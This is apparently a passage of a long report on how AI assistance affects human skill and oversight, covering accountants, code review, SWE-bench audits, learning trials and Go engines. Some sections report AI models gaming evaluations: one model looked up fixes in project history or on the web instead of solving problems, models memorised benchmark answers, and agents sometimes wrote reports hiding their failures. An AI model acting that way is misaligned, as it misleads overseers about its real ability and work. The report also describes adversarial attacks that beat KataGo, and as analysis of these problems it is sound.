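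### Whether people notice their own decline

Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, told the researchers that there had been no danger because the software worked. While it was running, nobody had asked her how she would manage without it. Gillen's pilots also overrated their own skill.

Skilled workers noticed the problem sooner in a study of cancer specialists. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) follows the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans at a hospital group with five sites. The 42 participants included doctors, the physicists who adjust the machines and the specialists who design the plans. Planning became 15 per cent faster, the plans looked better on the standard charts of radiation dose, and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, though, some said that their intuition was "rusting" or that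 they approved plans too quickly. One admitted accepting suggestions without knowing why the system had made them.

Ehsan and colleagues call such harms asymptomatic because performance figures do not show them. But the specialists noticed them within months and asked for a remedy, and the researchers added a display showing which colleague had changed a plan, when and why. So this study is better evidence that the harms are hidden from managers than that they are hidden from workers.

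The evidence for the loss itself is also weaker than the paper's language suggests. The researchers relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. These methods can show that people feel less sharp, but they don't measure how well those people would plan a treatment without help.

The specialists may have noticed a decline sooner than the accountants because they had to review each plan and could feel themselves disagreeing less. Several plans may be acceptable for one patient, so they often had reason to ask what they would have done. At AccComp, each report had one correct version, and the accountants had no reason to form a view of their own. But the specialists were also talking to researchers throughout the year, which may have prompted them to look for a decline.

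### When a loop feeds itself

A feedback loop between skill loss and reliance on software can level off before all the skill is gone. Suppose an accountant loses 10 points of skill, so she relies more on the software and loses another 5, then 2.5, and so on. Her total loss settles at 20 points. If each loss instead led to another at least as large, she would keep losing skill until she had none left. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues show the direction of each effect but not its size, so we can't tell from their diagram which of these happened.

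*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses a mathematical model to work out a condition for a whole community instead of one firm. In the model, a person needs two kinds of knowledge to do a task well. A doctor, for example, needs general medical knowledge, which she shares with other doctors, and an understanding of the patient in front of her. Studying the patient gives her that understanding and also adds a little to general knowledge, but she isn't rewarded for adding to it. When AI gives her good advice about the patient, she studies less. General knowledge goes out of date, and fewer people are renewing it.

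Whether the shared stock collapses depends on how sharply people cut back on learning when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2 per cent. In the model, collapse becomes a trap when the elasticity is above 4.

The number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain the shared stock with the reward for learning when the stock is already small. The effort shrinks with the square of the stock, because there is less to go out of date. The reward shrinks more slowly, with the square root. If people are learning just enough to maintain the stock and a shock cuts it to a quarter, maintenance needs one sixteenth of the old effort, while the reward for learning halves.

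| Elasticity of effort | Effort people now make | Effort needed to maintain the stock | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 of the old level | 1/16 | The stock recovers |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | Borderline |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/16 | The stock keeps shrinking |

Above 4, whether a community keeps its shared knowledge also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is only moderately accurate, a community with plenty of shared knowledge can keep it, but one that falls below a tipping point moves towards having none. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy the community loses its shared knowledge however much it had to begin with. Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge, but a community can recover from any level above zero.

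Each person in the model studies less because that is sensible for her, and the harm falls on those who come later. The decline happens without anyone being complacent or deceived, so telling people about the risk wouldn't stop it unless that changed what they gain from learning.

#### How far to trust the model

The collapse depends on the strong assumptions that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge and that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge in an extension of the model, the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero.

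*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique, objects that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort that the result depends on. An elasticity above 4 would be drastic, since halving the reward would cut effort by more than 15/16. AccComp's accountants came close to that when training was voluntary, but one team is not enough to estimate the elasticity for a whole profession. Compulsory training makes effort less elastic. Acemoglu and colleagues give the minimum years of medical training as an example.

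The model also replaces each generation with a new and identical one. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the stability results would change if generations overlapped. The AccComp case offers some support, because Carol still had the skill after her staff had lost it, and she insisted that they relearn it. But if the older generation retires before teaching anyone, it only delays the problem.

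In the model, more sharing of what people learn always lowers the tipping point and raises the accuracy of AI that a community can tolerate. The gain is modest, though, because once a community is large, making it ten times larger adds only a fixed amount to that accuracy.

The other remedy is to restrict the AI. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises this as a temporary moratorium while shared knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes the model's remedy as politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a health ministry ordering software to give patients worse advice. Compulsory practice would be easier to defend.

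AccComp lost its knowledge, but the software's maker, the tax agency and the people who ran the courses still had theirs, which is probably why two years was enough. If every accounting firm bought the same program, its maker would hold much of the remaining practical knowledge. A mistake by the maker could then reach every client, and few accountants elsewhere could explain it.

### Was the skill worth keeping?

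The software saved the accountants time and made fewer mistakes than they had. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that an accounting manager at AccComp still considered it highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. The researchers do not object to people losing truly obsolete skills, such as changing gears by hand in a car. If AccComp had kept the program, its accountants might have gone on filing correct reports for years.

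But the accountants were still legally responsible for those reports. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues noted in 2018 that errors can raise the company's tax bill and, in extreme cases, lead to prison for the accountant. Clients were also paying for professional judgement, and one asked how it could trust the firm's figures. A firm that can't do a task without one supplier's software also has little bargaining power when that supplier raises its prices.

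The accountants needed to know which steps the program performed and to be able to tell whether a report made sense. Little of this required calculating depreciation by hand every month. A list of the program's tasks, written before managers replaced it, would have shown that someone had to record the depreciation differences. The accountants might have kept their ability to judge reports, with little effort, by working through a few real cases by hand each year, though nobody has tested how few would be enough.

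## Programmers who review code written by AI

Unlike AccComp's tax reports, software has no single correct version, since two programmers can solve the same problem in different ways. Programmers therefore write automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected results. A test for a program that sorts names might supply ten names and check that the program returns them in alphabetical order.

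Passing the tests is a proxy for software that works in every situation users meet and that other programmers can still understand and change years later. A sorting program can pass its test and still misplace names with accents. It can also sort every name correctly but be so tangled that programmers avoid changing it. Users report the first kind of failure, which gives software an outcome check like the count of interval cancers in breast screening. The second kind shows up only as slower work in later years, and people rarely trace that to a particular piece of code.

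Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The figure is self-reported, and it doesn't show how carefully people reviewed that code. According to *Anthropic Employee Quote Crystallizes State of AI Confusion at Work* (2026), Anthropic also quoted an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

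### What project maintainers rejected

Researchers often compare AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem began as a bug report or request that a programmer later resolved. The AI system is given the report and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change without access to the tests that will check it. It scores a point if all of them pass.

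METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the projects would have wanted these changes. In its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the programmers who decide what an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. ("PR" means pull request, a proposed change.) The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects, and the changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

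METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of the AI changes that had passed the tests, or about half after the adjustment.

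METR recorded why reviewers rejected changes. Some changes did not fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Later Claude models made fewer of the serious mistakes, so more of their rejected changes failed on code quality alone. Better tests could catch the first two kinds of failure, but no test of what the code does can catch the third. Software that checks style might have caught part of it, but METR could not run such software on the old versions of the projects.

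The study has other limits. The AI systems had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after review, so METR does not claim that the models couldn't do better. The changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and newer models may perform better. The maintainers also disagreed with their projects' own past decisions on almost a third of the human changes. This noise is substantial, but it affects human and AI changes alike, so it can't explain the gap between them.

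These results support the recognition premise. The maintainers knew that every change had passed the tests, and they still found fault with half of them, unlike the mammogram readers who felt reassured when the software flagged nothing. But METR had no comparison group of beginners, so nobody knows how much expertise it took to find the faults. The maintainers may also have been unusually alert, because METR paid them to review each change and offered a bonus for good reviews. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

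### Who found the flaws in the benchmarks

A coding benchmark is also a proxy, for how well a model can program. OpenAI uses such scores partly to decide whether a model is safe to release. To create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older set, then kept 500.

Eighteen months later OpenAI rejected the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so the company checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

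Most of the faulty tests rejected good code. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentioned that name, so correct solutions that used a different one failed. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI started from problems that a model had failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code. METR's maintainers looked only at code that had passed, and they found tests that accept bad code. Rejecting good code lowers a model's score and accepting bad code raises it, so both faults could distort the same score of 80 per cent.

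Three experts per problem had let these faults through in 2024, which is a problem for the premise that people can recognize when a metric has failed. They probably did so because someone reading a test has to imagine every correct solution it would reject. By 2026, reviewers could look at thousands of model attempts that had failed the tests, some of which were correct.

OpenAI also suspected that models had seen the answers during training, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. To test this, it had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem and try to get them to reveal details they could only have memorised. A second model graded the replies, another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people read the examples the company published. All three models could reproduce the official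 fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By July 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation too, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents then investigated them by running the tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five engineers judged each of the 286 problems before seeing the automatic analysis.

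| Audit | Who chose the problems | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, faulty tests | OpenAI, from o3's failures | At least six engineers each | 59.4% of 138 faulty |
| Verified, memorised answers | No selection | GPT-5 and other models, with people reading the published examples | All three models knew some answers |
| Pro, agent review | Automatic filter | AI agents, then a researcher | 200 of 731 broken |
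| Pro, engineer review | Automatic filter | Five engineers each | 249 of 731 broken |

Engineers and models therefore relied on each other to find the flaws. In the first audit, engineers used models' failed attempts to decide where to look, and in the last they used a filter. They never saw the other 445 problems in SWE-bench Pro, so their count leaves out any flaws the filter missed.

Outsiders had also noticed some of this. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* criticised the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it. In the discussion, someone who had audited the whole set said that 15 to 24 per cent of its problems were unsolvable and that the benchmark's maintainers had not replied to a report of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped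 the benchmark before OpenAI did because some models were copying the fix from the project's stored history.

Specialists noticed that the proxy was failing while its numbers still looked excellent, and OpenAI reversed its advice within about five months. By contrast, American clinics used computer-aided detection on mammograms for well over a decade before there was clear evidence of whether it helped. But rival companies and many independent researchers study a famous benchmark and have reasons to find fault with it, while few people outside a company will ever look at the tests for its payroll system.

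### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who use AI learn to judge code. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could produce the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

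In Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes rather than 25, and that difference could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

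The gap was widest on questions that asked people to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the people without AI hit more errors while programming and learned by fixing them. They had not planned to compare question types, so this is weaker evidence than the overall result. But finding errors is the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most, and programming without AI exercises it more than any other skill.

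Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
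| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Half of the AI users therefore scored about as well as people without AI, or better. The people who asked the AI to fix their errors learned least and took longest. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Curious programmers may both ask for explanations and do well on quizzes. If so, telling an incurious colleague to ask more questions would help less than a reader might expect from the table.

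This is never-skilling, since the participants failed to learn a new tool. The quiz came right afterwards, so it doesn't establish whether they would have caught up over the next month. But programmers adopt new tools throughout their careers, so the gaps in their skills could grow if they keep failing to learn them. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which leave the user with fewer questions to think about, but they tested only a chat assistant.

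The people with AI seem to have known that they were learning less, since they rated their own learning lower than the other group did. This is slight evidence against the concealment premise. In the pilot studies, about a third of the people on the first recruitment platform who were told to work without AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after stricter warnings. An employer who schedules practice without AI may likewise find that some staff quietly use it.

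#### Newer experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials on the effects of only a few minutes of AI help. The trials involved 1,222 people and covered fractions and reading comprehension. In the first, one group could ask GPT-5 for answers to 12 fraction problems, then lost access without warning and had to do three more problems alone. They solved 57 per cent of those three, compared with 74 per cent in a group that never had AI.

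Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the unaided group but only six from the AI group, where weak solvers could pass using GPT-5's answers. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone on easy problems beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, a difference still unlikely to be due to chance.

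About three in five AI users in the second trial had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. People who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89 per cent, well above the score of the group that never had access. An unused assistant can't have taught them anything, so these groups must differ considerably for reasons unrelated to AI.

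Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem, and those who had asked for answers skipped more. Participants were paid the same however many problems they solved, so the drop in performance may reflect less willingness to try rather than less ability. The researchers who studied Polish endoscopists suspected something similar. People could regain the willingness to try much faster than a lost skill.

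Not every experiment found harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher afterwards without it, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gains lasted for people who had used it to explain concepts but not for those who had used it to produce text. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI help that was cheap, expensive or absent. Their scores rose by 1.32, 1.66 and 1.95 points, but the evidence that cheap help slowed learning is weak, since chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one between cheap help and no help nearly one time in ten.

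The experiments agree more about the effects of how people use AI than about the effects of using it at all. In three of them, participants who asked for explanations or hints did better without AI afterward than those who asked for finished work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect who they were rather than how they used it. None of the experiments followed working programmers for months or compared how well they reviewed other people's code before and after using AI.

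### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The resulting study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), describes a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that may fade once Claude does the coding. The recognition and decay premises therefore become one problem for the same person.

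One security engineer said it took experience to see the danger in a solution Claude had proposed, which was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a very talented junior engineer might have. Others described how using Claude can weaken the ability to spot such problems. A programmer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, and in the process learns how the whole system works. When Claude takes her straight to the bug, she doesn't learn this.

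At the time, more than half of the staff thought they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. But between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input roughly doubled, from an average of about 10 per session to 21, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude was writing most of the code.

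Some staff were not worried. One expected the old skills to come back if anyone needed them, and another doubted that programming would ever go back to the way it was. Several compared the change with earlier ones, such as the move to programming languages that manage memory automatically. One of them noted that most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory as a result, and few have needed it since.

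That precedent is encouraging, but the comparison is weak in one respect. A compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, and decades of use have exposed most of its faults. A request in ordinary English leaves much unsaid, and an AI system has to guess the rest. Because it may misunderstand the request, programmers can't yet safely stop reading its code the way they can with a compiler's output.

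The study did not measure anyone's skill. The staff answered their own employer without anonymity, and enthusiastic or worried people may have been more likely to take part. The study still counts against the concealment premise, because the engineers raised the danger themselves, and some already solve occasional problems without Claude to maintain their skills. But noticing a danger is easier than judging its size. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers who knew their projects well, and that those developers overestimated how much it helped them.

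### AI systems as reviewers

If people lose the ability to review code, other AI systems might do it instead. They don't tire or rush, and a company can run many of them. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's agents did work that used to need expensive experts. They found 200 broken problems, while the engineers found 249. OpenAI would have dropped the benchmark on either figure.

Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that the company Cursor built an agent to review models' attempts at SWE-bench Pro. The agent found that in 63 per cent of its successes, one Claude model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked those routes, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If the model had needed to look up all those fixes, its score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14, so it could apparently solve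 most of those problems unaided. The agent found real cheating, but someone still had to run the second test to find out how much it affected the score.

#### Who checks the reviewer

The engineers' separate review is the only evidence of how well OpenAI's agents did. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74 per cent of the cases the agents had flagged. They disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 69 problems, and the agents in 4.1 per cent, or about 30. Part of the gap may only be a difference in labelling, since the engineers tended to see several faults in one problem. But this type of fault matters most for proxy failure, because it makes the scores overstate how good the software is.

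The agents also had an easier job than an ordinary reviewer because they could compare each problem with an official fix and many failed attempts, which someone reviewing new code doesn't have.

An AI reviewer may also repeat the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code. Suppose a manager asks for a program that deletes inactive accounts. She means accounts that customers have closed, but the AI system interprets "inactive" as unused for a month. It writes the program and a test for it, and the test passes. A second copy of the same model, reviewing the work, may well interpret the request the same way and approve it. A colleague who has dealt with customers returning after a long holiday would probably object.

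Using a model from another company helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and they may not. In OpenAI's memory probe, models from three competing companies had all learned answers from the same public code. Models that learn from the same material may pick up the same bad habits, though neither of OpenAI's audits measured how often two models make the same error. Human reviewers can also make the same mistakes, as happened in 2024 when three engineers reviewed each problem.

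#### Where the checking ends

Every check described here ultimately relied on a person's judgment. OpenAI's researcher made the final decision on each problem the agents had investigated, and engineers had decided what counted as a fault. But the researcher worked from the agents' summaries, and a person who reads only a summary isn't checking the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes write reports that hide their failures.

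METR counted code as good if the maintainers would accept it. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. If maintainers get used to long-winded code and start accepting it, AI systems would score higher on the same test without writing any better.

A company can still check its AI reviewer without having experts read every change. If experts review 100 randomly chosen changes that the AI approved and find faults in 10, the true fault rate among approved changes is probably between about 5 and 18 per cent. That is precise enough to show whether the reviewer is any good, and a handful of people could repeat the check every month. Sampling works less well for rare but serious faults. If one change in 1,000 contains a dangerous security hole, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

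Sampling therefore reduces the number of experts a company needs, but those who remain have to be good.

### Training the next reviewers

Beginners have traditionally learned to judge code by writing simple programs and having senior colleagues correct them. AI can now write those programs, so a company may see less reason to hire beginners. If many companies hire fewer of them, there will be fewer experienced reviewers in fifteen years. Rinta-Kahila, who studied AccComp, told Lenharo that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience. A senior engineer at Anthropic learned to recognise a right answer by programming "the hard way", and thought that someone starting now would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

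Beginners who do get hired may also get less teaching. Anthropic's staff reported that junior colleagues now ask Claude questions they used to ask more experienced coworkers. One senior engineer found this sad but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. That could be true, since people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without it. But a senior colleague can also notice when a beginner has asked the wrong question.

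What beginners learn may depend on how their managers judge them. Shen and Tamkin told everyone in their study to work as fast as they could, as many employers do. The four people who had the AI write everything were the fastest. They finished two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked the AI only about concepts, but scored 26 points lower on the quiz.

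## Go players after AI surpassed them

Software has played Go far better than professional players since 2016, but they still choose every move themselves, unlike programmers, who can hand much of their work to AI. The professionals' play has improved, which counts against the idea that people lose a skill whenever a machine overtakes them at it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

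It is hard to tell who is winning a game of Go. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* explains that a chess program can roughly judge a position by counting the remaining pieces, but in Go every stone is worth the same, and the lead depends on which groups will survive. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, estimated the winner with a neural network trained on millions of games the program had played against itself.

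Go players call an engine's estimate of the chance of winning the win rate, and they use it as a proxy for how good a position is. When they review a game, they look at how much each move raised or lowered it. But the win rate is an estimate of how the engine would fare against an equal opponent, so a position with a win rate of 60 per cent may be bad for a person who can't find the right follow-up moves.

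### Better moves, by the engine's measure

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It compared the win rate after each move with the win rate after the best move chosen by KataGo, a free Go engine. If KataGo's move led to a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's to 52, the player scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

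After AI surpassed human players, most moves improved by about 0.6 points, while the first move in each game to depart from every earlier game improved by about 1.1. These new moves were 0.6 points worse than other moves before AI and 0.1 worse afterwards, so players had become better at departing from tradition.

The study covered the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. By KataGo's estimate, a player who gave away 0.6 points less on each of those 30 moves would be about 18 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent who had not improved.

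The score comes from an AI, however, so players would score higher for copying KataGo's habits even where those habits were bad. A higher score very probably does mean better play on average, because KataGo is so strong. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player lost the first game of a three-game match against it in July 2026. But the score can't reveal a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Tournament results can't show whether players overall have improved either, because every game has one winner however much both players have improved.

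There is some evidence that the engines caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also cites a study in which younger players improved much more than older ones, the opposite of what one would expect if engines were stopping younger players from learning.

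### Understanding or memory

Players could raise their scores by memorising the engine's openings without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues looked for signs of this. About 40 per cent of the players' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 per cent had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that no earlier game contains. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

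These results make pure copying unlikely, but players may still rely a good deal on memory. Much of an opening consists of exchanges in one corner, so a player can use a memorised corner sequence at move 30 even when the game as a whole is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be memorised, since it may be its second choice, which players see when they study with it.

In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues studied these corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before engines became public in 2017, the four most common sequences made up 8 to 13 per cent of those played. Afterwards, the top four's share rose to 37 per cent, and one sequence that almost nobody had played before reached 18.7 per cent. The strongest players converged most, which Choi and colleagues attribute to their greater ability to learn from a machine that gives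 no explanations. Another possible explanation is that strong players simply memorise more.

Players now spend less time on the corner sequences and more on the later stages of the game, which they can't prepare in advance. An official of the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) told 세계일보 (*프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*) that people can't follow the engine's lines all the way, and that fights in the centre often start at the point where players depart from those lines.

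It is disputed whether players have also improved after move 60. Games in Choi's data last about 215 moves on average, so the first 60 are little more than a quarter. One commenter on the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* claims that all the improvement comes before move 60. Shin and colleagues can't settle this, because they analyzed only the first 60 moves, on the grounds that learning from AI seemed concentrated in the early game. Even if the claim is right, players whose openings improved and whose later play stayed the same have not lost any skill.

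Lee Sedol expected Go engines to narrow the gap between players. 곽 (2026), in *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌*, reported that Lee told a business forum in July 2026 that the opposite had happened. He said lower-ranked players now hardly ever beat the top ones, who had understood and used AI better. This is one player's impression, but it is some evidence against the view that the gains come mostly from memorization, since everyone can look up the same moves.

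Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 young players in Seoul, said in 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that pupils who always get the answer quickly may lose the ability to think for themselves. He fears that a child who relies on AI before grasping the basics will only be able to solve familiar problems. The studies of professional games can't test this, because their data end in 2021 and probably include few players who had studied with engines since early childhood.

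### Chess lessons for grandmasters

If engines contain knowledge that people lack, experts might learn it from them directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

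The researchers compared lines of play AlphaZero selected with lines it had evaluated and rejected, and looked for patterns of activity inside its network that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve on new positions and the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They called each remaining pattern a concept and used it to produce a set of chess puzzles.

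In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened the shelter around the enemy king, and only then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The weakened shelter let AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, which is normally a bad trade and would otherwise have lost the game.

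The grandmasters solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, then tried new puzzles built on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 25 per cent of the puzzles to solving 47 per cent. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. There was also no comparison group, and the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players were again judged against an AI.

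If the gain is real, the grandmasters learned something that nobody had put into words for them. The laser builders Collins studied learned in a similar way from other people. The grandmasters learned from a machine, though they already knew enough chess to see the point of its examples.

### The rings that KataGo misjudged

Three years after KataGo came out, researchers found a way to beat it that took very little skill at Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that opponent rather than to play well. The training used about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

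The attacking program lost to human amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 steps of search before each move, enough to play better than any person. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million steps, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounded the ring from outside. A ring needs defending like any other group, but KataGo treated it as safe and played elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. Often the estimate collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring, when it was too late to save the game.

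The likely cause is that KataGo learned its win rates by playing against itself. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) suggests that an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way does not explore enough to expose such errors. A second copy of a coding model may approve the first copy's mistake for a similar reason. The win rate was an excellent proxy in the positions that came up in training, but it failed when an opponent steered the game into other positions.

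Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. That counts against the recognition premise, because these players had kept their skill and studied the engine's judgements closely. They probably missed the flaw because exposing it takes moves that would lose to any competent person, so a strong player had no reason to try them. A program that tried whatever beat KataGo did not rule those moves out.

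People quickly understood the flaw once the program had found it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the program's games. Using it without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other players used the same method to beat several other engines. According to Tseng and colleagues, people can easily tell a novice how to defend against it.

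The first sign of trouble was that the engine lost games, which anyone who knows the rules could see. Checking who won a game of Go is immediate and takes almost no effort, unlike counting interval cancers in breast screening. But a list of losses doesn't explain the fault, and it took people who understood Go to recognize that the engine misjudged rings of stones.

### Attempts at repair

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings of stones. The versions trained this way defended well against the original attacker. Researchers then trained new attackers against each repaired version, and these won with different kinds of rings.

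| Defender | Steps of search per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on more rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on still more | 65,536 | 56% |
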